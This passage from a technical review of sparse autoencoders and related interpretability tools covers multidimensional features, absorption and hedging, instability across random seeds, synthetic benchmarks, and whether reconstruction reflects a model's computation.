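A transcoder describes what an MLP layer does to its input, whereas an SAE only describes a vector. Some of the new transcoders also have a direct linear path from input to output, so they do not need latents for the linear part of the computation. This path improved their reconstruction of the MLP outputs.

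The tools that span layers address features that a network builds up over several layers. McDougall and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders with ordinary ones on a sample prompt and found that the cross-layer ones needed fewer latents to account for the same share of the influence on the model's answer. But for each layer it reads from, a cross-layer transcoder needs one set of output directions for that layer and another for each later layer. A 26-layer model requires 351 sets, and the team trained these transcoders only for the two smallest models.

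These tools partly remove the restriction to one layer, which SAEs had made part of the method, but they introduce another simplification. An active latent adds a fixed direction to each layer it writes to, and the relative sizes of these contributions are always the same. A single latent therefore cannot represent context-dependent changes that attention or a later MLP layer makes to the feature.

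Other changes strengthened the sparsity assumption. McDougall and colleagues penalised latents that were active too often and eliminated all those active on more than 10% of tokens. Rarer latents were slightly easier to interpret in their tests, but a single latent can no longer represent a feature present in a fifth of all tokens. They also used Matryoshka training, in which smaller dictionaries nested within a larger one have to reconstruct the activation vector on their own. This discourages narrow latents from taking over part of a broader latent's role.

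*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* states that the team no longer treats better SAEs as a research priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found that SAEs did worse than simple linear classifiers at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. But outside researchers still use the tools, for example in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

### One description or a family of partial models

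Much of the variety in these releases is compatible with a single description of the network. Dictionaries for different sites describe different vectors, and the architecture determines how those vectors fit together. On this reading, each new dictionary makes the description more complete.

Work on crosscoders partly supports this reading. McDougall and colleagues combined latents from single-layer SAEs into one dictionary and found that many represented roughly the same concept at different layers. They removed the duplicates and initialized a crosscoder with the rest. The crosscoder's directions stayed fairly close to their initial values during training, so the single-layer dictionaries were a useful approximation to a joint one. The evidence would be stronger if a crosscoder trained from random directions had found the same ones.

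Dictionaries of different widths for the same site are harder to reconcile because they break up the same vectors differently. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether any width yields a list of units that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. The study used eight SAEs for GPT-2 and two from Gemma Scope. Most of the team worked outside Google DeepMind, though Neel Nanda co-authored both this study and Gemma Scope.

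"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests the effect of adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already represents that information, and the sum now counts it twice. Larger dictionaries contained latents of both kinds. In one GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 of them, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the next smaller dictionary, which had 768. Small dictionaries therefore omit some of the information in large ones, rather than only summarizing it more coarsely, as Bricken and colleagues had tentatively suggested they do.

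Other latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in the smaller one. A small dictionary might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, while a larger one has nine for combinations such as "blue square". The larger dictionary needs only one active latent per object instead of two, but its latents don't show that colour and shape vary separately.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training another SAE on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein down into parts that included science, famous people and German. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. However, the second SAE is built on the assumption that directions are sparse sums of other directions, and it left about 45% of their variance unexplained. The network might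 still use "Einstein" as a single unit whose direction happens to lie near those of related concepts.

*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs with 262,000 latents and medium sparsity for finding latents linked to a behaviour, but suggests that transcoders with 16,000 latents may be better for tracing computations, because larger ones require too much compute. This advice also resembles Weisberg's multiple-models idealization, in which different partial models serve different purposes.

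The partial-models reading is currently the better supported one for dictionaries that differ in width and sparsity. A larger dictionary reconstructs more, but nobody has shown that the latents converge on a stable set as width grows, so we can't treat greater width as a limit in which the dictionary becomes accurate, as the ideal gas law does at low density. The network may still have a single correct list of features that SAEs fail to find, though Leask and colleagues are unsure whether such a list exists. Even if the dictionaries are partial models, each would still have to be shown to be useful for its own purpose.

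## The assumption that each feature is one direction

All four studies describe an activation vector as a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by one number. Since 2024, researchers have tested this description on concepts with an obvious order, such as weekdays or the number of characters in a line, and found that it is not strictly true.

### Three claims

Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined a linear representation by two claims: each feature is one-dimensional, so its state is a single number that multiplies a single direction, and features behave linearly. Chris Olah, a co-author, explained in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that linear behavior has two requirements. When two features are present, their vectors add up, and when a feature becomes more intense, its vector grows longer without turning.

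Elhage and colleagues make a third, separate claim that a feature's meaning does not depend on the values of other features. They call this decomposability. Two features can satisfy it even if they often occur together.

Suppose a network stores the time of day like a clock hand, as (r cos θ, r sin θ), where θ is the time and r is how strongly the text refers to it. This feature is two-dimensional, but it is still linear because its vector can be added to others and scaled. The neuron that fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for "diplomacy" is one-dimensional but violates the scaling condition, because what it represents changes with how strongly it fires.

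*Toy Models of Superposition* refers readers to an appendix called "What about Multidimensional Features?", which the team never published. Olah acknowledged this in 2024 and called the original definition confusing. He considers linearity, meaning that features add and scale, a deeper claim than one-dimensionality. Most interpretability methods would need little change if some features had several dimensions, but researchers would be "back to the drawing board" if linearity were false.

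### Weekdays and months on a circle

A two-dimensional plot is weak evidence of a two-dimensional feature, because two separate one-dimensional features plotted together also fill a plane. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test. It calls a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that are never active together, as dog breeds might be. A continuous circle meets neither condition, because its coordinates satisfy x² + y² = 1, so each determines the other up to sign, and both are nonzero at nearly every point.

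Engels and colleagues sorted the latents of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters with similar directions, reconstructed activation vectors using one cluster at a time, and scored the results on both conditions. Of the 1,000 clusters, those for weekdays, months and twentieth-century years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. In each, the items lay around a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, had similar circles for weekdays and months.

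To test whether models use such circles, the researchers asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, while Llama correctly answered 29 and 143. They then moved the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of that token's activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. GPT-2 also has the circles but correctly answered only 8 weekday and 10 month questions, so a model can have a circle without being able to do this arithmetic.

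### Seven spokes or a continuous ring

Even if a model represents the days of the week as seven points on a circle, they could still be seven one-dimensional features whose directions lie in one plane. Olah suggested that if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would favour a single continuous feature. Engels and colleagues had seen something like this in Mistral, where "very early" moved a day's vector towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next.

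*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated the test with controls, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far.

Llama also completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Pushing the weekday's vector halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equal push along a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. Llama therefore represents the time of day mostly outside the plane of the weekdays.

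When a sentence gave two days equal weight, the vector stayed near the spoke of one of them and moved 21–27% closer to the centre, so these ambiguous sentences did not fill the gaps between days either. We would expect this from seven one-dimensional features that vary in strength.

Gupta and colleagues also made small changes to the vector in layer 2 and measured the effect on later layers. The effect was smallest near the seven days and larger between them. Earlier work had found that behaviour changes smoothly around the ring, but that work had steered the model close to the model's output.

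The weekday circle is therefore weaker evidence against one-dimensional features than it first appeared. However, weekdays are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work. They also caution that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of a distinct state.

Their results are some of the best evidence for linearity. In excerpts from web pages, vectors for the same weekday were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. When the researchers replaced each excerpt's final weekday with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven vectors, the scatter fell to 0.23. The preceding text had mostly added the same vector to all seven days and left their arrangement intact, as linearity and decomposability require. The architecture makes some of this likely, since every layer adds its output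 to the residual stream.

### Covering a circle with latents

An SAE can describe seven separate states perfectly with seven latents, but a continuous circle is harder to describe. Suppose the activation vector is a = (cos θ, sin θ), with every angle equally likely, and the SAE has k latents with unit-length directions evenly spaced around the circle, each active only on its own arc.

If φ is the angle between a and the nearest direction, the best value for that latent is cos φ, and the squared error is sin² φ. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of cos(π/k) produces exactly these values. Averaged over the arc from −π/k to π/k, the squared error is

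½ − (k/4π) sin(2π/k).

The vector's total variance is 1, so this is also the share of variance left unexplained. The last column adds a penalty of λ = 0.1 for each active latent, as in the Gemma Scope loss.

| Latents k | Width of each arc | Average squared error | Largest squared error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0.182 | 0.500 | 0.282 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.050 | 0.146 | 0.150 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 0.013 | 0.038 | 0.113 |
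| 32 | 11.25° | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.103 |

For large k, the average error is close to π²/(3k²). Doubling the number of latents cuts it to about a quarter, but it never reaches zero.

Four latents could reconstruct every point perfectly if two of them were active at once, because the two axes and their opposites cover the whole plane. The loss would then be just the penalty, 2λ = 0.2. It would fall to 0.17 if the SAE dropped the weaker latent wherever doing so lowered the loss. Eight arcs have a lower loss than either. The loss therefore favors cutting the circle into many pieces, even though a single angle is enough to specify any point on it.

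If θ were the time of day, a researcher might label the latents "early morning", "late morning" and so on, but no latent would represent the time itself. A wider dictionary would split these latents into ones covering shorter periods, as Bricken and colleagues suspected might happen with continuous features.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a very similar case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model. Haiku can continue text that has a fixed line width and break each line in the right place. To do this, it has to track how many characters are already on the line, although it receives only tokens.

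The average activation vectors for character counts from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve, and six dimensions are needed to capture 95% of their variance. A linear formula still predicts the count from the residual stream after the first layer with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. This accuracy does not show that the model represents the count as a single direction, because a curve can rise steadily along one direction while turning in others.

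The researchers had a crosscoder dictionary of 10 million latents for Haiku. Ten of these latents track a single variable, the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen at higher counts. Two or three are active at a time, and together the ten reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

Although character counts are whole numbers, it seems less plausible here than for weekdays that the curve is just a row of separate states. Classifiers trained to identify the exact count had a typical error of 5 characters, so the vectors for neighbouring counts are hard to tell apart.

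Haiku also uses the curve. When the researchers replaced a vector's position in the six-dimensional space with the average position for a different count, they could change whether the model broke the line. Removing this space strongly affected predictions only where the next token was a line break.

The geometry makes the computation easier to follow. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current character count so that it lines up with a similar curve for the line width, shifted by a fixed amount. The dot product between the two is then large when a certain number of characters remain. The same step takes many separate interactions to describe in latents, and Gurnee and colleagues call this added burden a "complexity tax".

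They still defend the latents, which led them to the curve after a first attempt without latents had made little progress. Studying the curve directly takes researchers a lot of time and works best when they already know which variable to look for.

T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports SAE latents in open models with similar hill-shaped responses to position. Automatically written labels, which describe one latent at a time, often didn't capture what these latents do in counting.

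### What ordinary SAEs do with curved features

Researchers call these curves and their higher-dimensional counterparts manifolds. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) formalizes the idea by mathematically relating the geometry of activation vectors to the structure of the underlying concept.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* builds on such work with a model in which each activation vector is the sum of one point from each of a few manifolds. The toy model's assumption is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray.

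In the best case, an SAE would describe a manifold with about as many latents as there are dimensions in the space it occupies, and would use the same latents for every point. The study tested five SAE designs on the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, using concepts such as colour, temperature and years. On average, the SAEs needed far more latents than this, and many of the latents overlapped. Among the latents for years, some responded to the last digit and became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

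The same problem appeared in synthetic data with 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices. SAEs came closest to the compact description when about four latents were active at a time. With fewer, they split the shapes into pieces, and with more, they used redundant latents.

This also affects steering, because changing a single latent can push a vector off the manifold. On the circle, suppose we start at (1, 0) and try to reach (0, 1) by adding v times the second direction. With v = 1, the vector turns only halfway to the target and is 1.41 times its normal length. With v = 10, it is still about 6 degrees short and is about ten times its normal length. This may be one reason steering Sonnet often required values far above a latent's normal maximum.

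### Do the replies rescue the assumption?

Olah replies that a multidimensional feature can be seen as a continuous collection of one-dimensional ones. Each point on the manifold has its own direction, so it still makes sense to train a probe for "Tuesday" or to steer with its direction. On this view, much of the existing work on directions remains valid. But a continuous feature contains infinitely many directions, and Olah accepts that none of them is special. The directions an SAE learns therefore depend partly on its size and penalty, so we cannot count the network's features by counting latents.

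Another possibility is that most features are one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues found few multidimensional features that they could interpret, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method had missed them. Their search grouped latents with similar directions, so it would miss the four-latent solution for our circle, because neighbouring directions in that solution are at right angles.

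*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* compared several ways of grouping latents for colours, weekdays and temperature. Grouping them by similarity of direction failed, but using statistics on which latents tend to be active together or to exclude each other worked better. These statistics also revealed an unexpected manifold for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. The paper calls manifolds ubiquitous, but it mostly examined concepts chosen because they vary continuously. Neither study shows what share of a model's features is one-dimensional.

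Grouping latents after training leaves the SAE unchanged, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* calls this "a workaround, not a solution". In *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025) change the dictionary itself. In their dictionaries for images, each concept has a map of values instead of a single number, and the map records where and how the concept appears. When a handwritten digit moved across a series of images, an ordinary SAE kept switching to different latents, while the new design kept the same concepts and shifted their maps. The experiments used only images, so it is unclear how much the design would help with language models.

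According to these replies, directions are still useful as a local description, but not every feature is one direction. In Engels and colleagues' version of the superposition hypothesis, an activation vector is a sum of many sparse, low-dimensional features in nearly perpendicular spaces. This version is more general but still an idealization, and they call their evidence for it preliminary. Ordinary SAEs still represent each feature as one direction, so this part of the toy model's assumption remains built into the method.

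Linearity has held up better, but fewer experiments have tested it. The weekday experiment supports addition for one concept, and steering often has the expected effect. The newer image dictionary and the manifold-based model both still add up their concepts' contributions, so neither tests addition. For language models as a whole, researchers have kept this part of the assumption.

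## The assumption of a fixed list of independent features

The toy networks of 2022 have a fixed number of features, which occur independently of each other in the main experiments. Researchers don't expect independence in a language model, since a text about golden retrievers is always about dogs, but the usual SAE loss still assumes it. A model's features could depend on each other and still form a fixed list. Leask and colleagues compared dictionary sizes to look for such a list, which they call canonical. If SAEs find this list, each latent should be active whenever its feature is present, and an SAE should learn the same latents regardless of its initial random weights. Researchers have tested both predictions since 2024.

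### How the sparsity penalty rewards a wrong dictionary

Suppose a model has a general feature for words that start with S and a specific feature for the word "short". Their directions are at right angles and each has strength 1 when present. The specific feature never occurs without the general one.

A faithful dictionary has one latent for each feature. Another dictionary keeps the general latent but replaces the specific one with a merged latent, whose direction points halfway between the two features. The general latent then stays inactive on "short". The penalties below are in multiples of λ:

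| Word | Faithful dictionary | L1 penalty | Dictionary with a merged latent | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "snake" | General latent at 1 | 1 | General latent at 1 | 1 |
| "short" | General and specific latents at 1 | 2 | Merged latent at 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly, so only the penalty distinguishes them, and it is lower for the wrong one. The encoder can easily switch the general latent off by subtracting the specific feature's reading from the general one's, which gives 1 − 0 = 1 for "snake" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short". In newer designs, training also rewards merging. With TopK, for example, merging frees a place for another latent.

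Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect absorption. They also proved that every step towards it pays off. If the specific latent takes over a share δ of the general feature, and all directions have length 1, the penalty on "short" is

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²).

This falls from 2 with no absorption to 1.62 at δ = ½ and 1.41 at δ = 1. (Their own proof lets the merged direction grow longer than 1, so their penalty falls all the way to 1.)

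A small experiment used four features at right angles in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the specific one) could occur only together with another (the general one), absorption appeared. The data contained no superposition, so dependence between features is enough to cause absorption. In a variant where the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time, absorption weakened but did not disappear. The general feature's latent had a value of 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present.

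The same thing happens in Gemma 2 2B. One of the Gemma Scope SAEs has a latent that seems to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It is inactive on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear classifier can detect the initial S from the activation vector. A latent for "short" is active instead. Its direction overlaps only slightly with the classifier's "starts with S" direction, but it is about five times as active as the general latent usually is, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Removing this latent damaged the model's ability to name the first letter, but removing it had little effect after Chanin and colleagues took the "starts with S" component out of its direction.

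They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and their own SAEs for two other models. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more of it. Spelling is a convenient test because the correct answer is known for every word, but it is an extreme case, since "short" always starts with S. It is harder to determine how often absorption affects more abstract concepts. However, their measure counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive, and *SAEBench* (2025), a standard collection of tests for SAEs, reports that absorption is often partial.

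Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a broad latent is replaced by several narrower ones. After splitting, a researcher can find and combine the narrower latents, such as those for capital and lowercase L. With absorption, the general latent still appears to detect its concept but has exceptions that are hard to predict. Anyone using a deception latent to monitor a model would need to know about these exceptions.

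### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A narrower dictionary reduces absorption but introduces another error. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features, which they call hedging.

The simplest case is an SAE with one latent and two features at right angles. The general feature occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with the specific feature in another 10%. If the latent points exactly along the general feature, it misses the specific feature whenever that occurs, and the average squared error is 0.10. If the encoder and decoder share a direction that is turned by an angle θ towards the specific feature, the average error is

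0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ).

This reaches its minimum of 0.070 at about 17 degrees. The best latent therefore always includes some of the specific feature, even though that feature is absent from three quarters of the inputs that activate the latent.

The sparsity penalty causes absorption, but the reconstruction error causes hedging, so a stronger penalty does not prevent hedging in this example. Hedging also does not require one feature to imply the other. When Chanin and colleagues made two features less likely to occur together, the latent learned a negative amount of the second. When the features were independent, the latent's direction was correct.

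To look for hedging in language models, the researchers trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, added 64 latents to each, and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's direction should move away from the new one's. For comparison, they also continued training a copy without the extra latents, and they subtracted the movement expected along random directions. The old latents moved more than expected at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536, and much more in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. In one case, a new latent for style sheet links in web pages took part of its direction from an older latent for the HTML attribute "rel", which such links use.

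No dictionary size avoids both absorption and hedging. The Matryoshka training of Gemma Scope 2 reduces absorption, but its small inner dictionaries increase hedging. Absorption subtracts specific features from a general latent's encoder and hedging adds them, so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two by changing each inner dictionary's weight in the loss. This worked almost perfectly for one general feature with three specific ones. On Gemma, it improved several benchmark scores, but both problems remained.

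### The same data and a different random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether SAEs find a unique list. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activation vectors in the same order and changed only the random seed, which determines the initial weights. They matched the latents in each pair of SAEs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, making the average similarity as high as possible each time. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

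Two SAEs from separate training runs on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents per SAE, the figure was 30%. Many of the unshared latents still had clear explanations. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A training run can therefore miss features that a researcher would want to know about.

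Low overlap between runs is compatible with a fixed list, since each run might learn a different part of a list much longer than the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose's results for nine SAEs on Pythia allow a rough check. If each run drew its latents at random from one list, and a latent had a 42% chance of appearing in any other run, about 1% of latents (0.58⁸) would appear in only one SAE. The actual figure was about 35%. A fixed list could still explain this if SAEs find some features nearly every time and others hardly ever. The most frequently active latents did tend to recur, though there were many exceptions.

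Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their latents, the opposite of what we would expect if they were close to completing a list. Longer training increased the overlap.

Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same random seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope. The latents that Balagansky and colleagues matched from layer to layer may therefore be similar partly because the SAEs started from the same weights.

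### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

A latent in one SAE can fail to reappear in another because the second SAE has missed something, or because the second SAE uses different directions to represent the same part of the activation space. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases with 96 SAEs trained from different seeds on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

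Their results for several SAE designs, each with 16,384 latents, show that the design matters:

| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

These shares are not directly comparable with the earlier study's 30% and 42%, though they look better. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, allowed several latents to match the same one, and used smaller dictionaries on a different model.

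The unstable latents in the TopK SAEs were active less often than the stable ones and responded more to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing stable latents harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable share fell with more training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Although individual unstable latents did not reappear, their directions occupied a similar subspace in every SAE. The main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable latents accounted for another SAE's almost as well as for its own. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the subspace's effective dimension is about 60% of the residual stream's, and even two random subspaces of that size overlap considerably. There is stronger evidence from a linear classifier trained to recognise unstable directions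 in one SAE, which did nearly as well on SAEs from other seeds.

To show how this could arise, Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the eighty almost every time. Although the other twenty also had definite directions, a latent for one of them had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another SAE, because many sets of directions in the plane work about equally well. The researchers do not claim that every unstable latent in GPT-2 has this cause.

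In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents was far lower, although automatic interpretability tests could still give these SAEs high scores. Stability therefore reflects structure that the network learned in training.

### Should SAEs aim for consistency?

Song and colleagues think researchers have given up too early on finding a common list of features. They want them to treat agreement between training runs as a goal and report it routinely. Their measure pairs the latents of two SAEs one to one and averages the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents reached 0.80 on Pythia-160M.

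This score is an average similarity, not the share of latents that match. For example, 70% of pairs could have a similarity of 0.98 and the rest 0.38. Song and colleagues' more detailed figures imply that about 83% of pairs were above 0.58. That is better agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but the threshold is lower, the dictionary is half the size, and Song and colleagues chose each design's settings for high consistency.

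Latents active about once per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 in their study, compared with 0.96 for the most common ones. Consistency is therefore lowest for rare concepts, which may include the ones that matter most for safety. More similar pairs also tended to be closer in meaning. A language model rated the agreement between their explanations at 8.3 out of 10 for the most similar pairs and 1.7 for the least similar.

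The studies disagree on which design gives the most stable latents. TopK was among the most consistent designs in Song and colleagues' study, while the L1 penalty gave the most stable latents in the other two. This may be partly because Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs had more latents that were rarely active, which lowered their average consistency.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer another way to increase stability. They collected latents from several SAEs and used those that reappeared most often to initialize a new SAE. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. But this method requires many training runs, and it produces stable latents partly by leaving out the unstable ones.

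Consistency between runs is also an imperfect measure of correctness. In synthetic data with 80 features, Song and colleagues' SAEs with 160 latents matched the true directions with a similarity of 0.95 but each other with only 0.77, because the extra latents can differ between runs. Conversely, consistency can be high even when a latent is wrong, since absorption lowers the penalty whatever the seed and every run may therefore learn the same wrong latent.

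### Dictionaries as summaries at a chosen resolution

Paulo and Belrose instead regard an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activation space into categories that can be divided further. Leask and colleagues likewise advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits their task.

Some of Leask and colleagues' results support this view. They used a second SAE to break down a large GPT-2 dictionary into parts, which closely resembled the latents of a much smaller SAE trained directly on GPT-2. Replacing the parts with their nearest counterparts from the small SAE made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Many latents in the large dictionary are therefore approximately combinations of latents in the small one, although small dictionaries also omit some information.

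Hu, Jiang and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) that researchers should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. They cite the reproducible subspaces in GPT-2 as an example of an explanation that may hold at one level and fail at a more detailed one.

On this view, an SAE can be useful without being canonical, but researchers have to give up Elhage and colleagues' aim of ruling out harmful mechanisms with a complete list of features. If a dictionary is one of many possible summaries, the absence of a latent for deception is weak evidence that the model has no such feature. Absorption is still an error at any resolution, because a latent that appears to track a feature fails to activate on some inputs where the feature is present.

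### Back to synthetic data

Researchers have returned to synthetic data to check SAEs against known features that depend on each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arranged 10,880 of their 16,384 features in 128 family trees. Each feature in a tree has up to four more specific features directly below it, and each tree has three levels below its root. Features with the same parent cannot be active together, just as a single animal cannot be both a dog and a bird. Base probabilities range from 40% for the most common features to 0.05% for the rarest, and features across the whole set are weakly correlated.

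The highest F1 score, about 0.88, came from a Matryoshka SAE, although it reconstructed the activation vectors comparatively poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the correlations, the SAEs explained more variance but detected features slightly less well.

The benchmark paper concludes that the main obstacle is the SAEs, not the linear representation hypothesis, but data generated under that hypothesis cannot support it. The benchmark also gives an SAE 4,096 latents for four times as many features, which makes hedging likely. The paper defends this choice on the grounds that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than there are true features, which assumes that a language model has a definite number of true features.

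Synthetic data can also show whether the tests used on real models are reliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on these data and compared their benchmark scores with how well they had recovered the known features. He also tested the benchmarks on SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Two of the six tests failed. One checks whether removing a few latents disrupts a classifier for one category without affecting the others. The other checks whether removing latents can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when classifying professions. At some settings, both gave SAEs lower scores the longer they had trained. The first test's score was among those that improved when Chanin and colleagues tried to balance hedging and absorption, so that improvement is now weaker evidence that their approach helped.

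The most reliable test trains classifiers on a few latents, using 113 datasets, but even with this test, variants of the same design were difficult to distinguish. Chanin could not check automatic explanations against known features, because synthetic features have no meaning to describe in words.

Interpretability researchers needed toy models again because they had to know the true features to test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovered them. The new toy models correct one distortion in the old ones, the assumption that features are independent, and include independence as a limiting case. In the four-feature experiment, the SAE recovers the correct features when they are independent but makes errors when one feature implies another.

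A physicist can measure a gas's density to work out whether the ideal gas law is accurate enough, but nobody can yet make the corresponding measurement on a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they do not know how many features to include in their benchmark or how strongly to correlate them, because the true values for language models are unknown. Their benchmark also keeps the older assumption that a fixed list exists, which no experiment on synthetic data can test for a language model.

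## The assumption that reconstructing activations captures the computation

The main toy network of 2022 is trained to reconstruct its input, and so is an SAE. Anyone who uses an SAE to explain a language model therefore assumes that a dictionary that reconstructs an activation vector well also captures what the network does with that vector. Synthetic benchmarks like Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's can't test this assumption, because their activation vectors don't feed into any later layer.

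### Variance and influence

Suppose an activation vector consists of two independent numbers. The first is 10 or −10 and the second is 0.5 or −0.5, with equal probability. The next layer ignores the first number and answers "yes" whenever the second is positive. The first number accounts for 100 of the total variance of 100.25, so an SAE can almost ignore the only number that matters:

| Reconstruction | Variance explained | Correct answers |
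|---|---|---|
| First number exact, second always 0 | 99.8% | 50% |
| First number wrong by 2, second exact | 96.0% | 100% |

The sparsity penalty adds to the problem. Under the Gemma Scope loss, dropping a feature of strength 0.5 increases the squared error by 0.25 and reduces the sparsity penalty by λ, so an SAE with λ above 0.25 gets a lower loss by dropping the feature.

A property with high variance can also disappear if the network spreads it over many directions. Suppose a passage of reasoning contains a cue, such as the word "therefore", and the network represents the cue with strength 3 in one direction and the reasoning itself with strength 0.3 in each of 100 perpendicular directions. Both parts have a squared length of 9. An L1 penalty of λ = 0.6 shrinks every latent by 0.3, which leaves the cue at 2.7 and the reasoning at zero. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features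 in Language Models?* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for a dictionary that could reconstruct the reasoning perfectly without the penalty. The proof concerns an idealized way of choosing latents and does not model SAE training.

Researchers would notice the failure in the two-number example if they ran the model on the reconstruction and measured its loss. But that loss is averaged over ordinary text. If a direction matters for one token in 10,000, and losing it raises the loss on that token by 2, the average rises by only 0.0002.

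Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the next layer uses only the second number. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's too. A perfect SAE for every layer would not explain those steps, because each SAE takes its own layer's true activation vector as input and none predicts one layer from another.

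### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

If good SAE scores indicated learned computation, SAEs should score badly on a network that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. Another kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest, and a third used Pythia's weights from before training. As a control, the trained model received fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different input each time it occurred.

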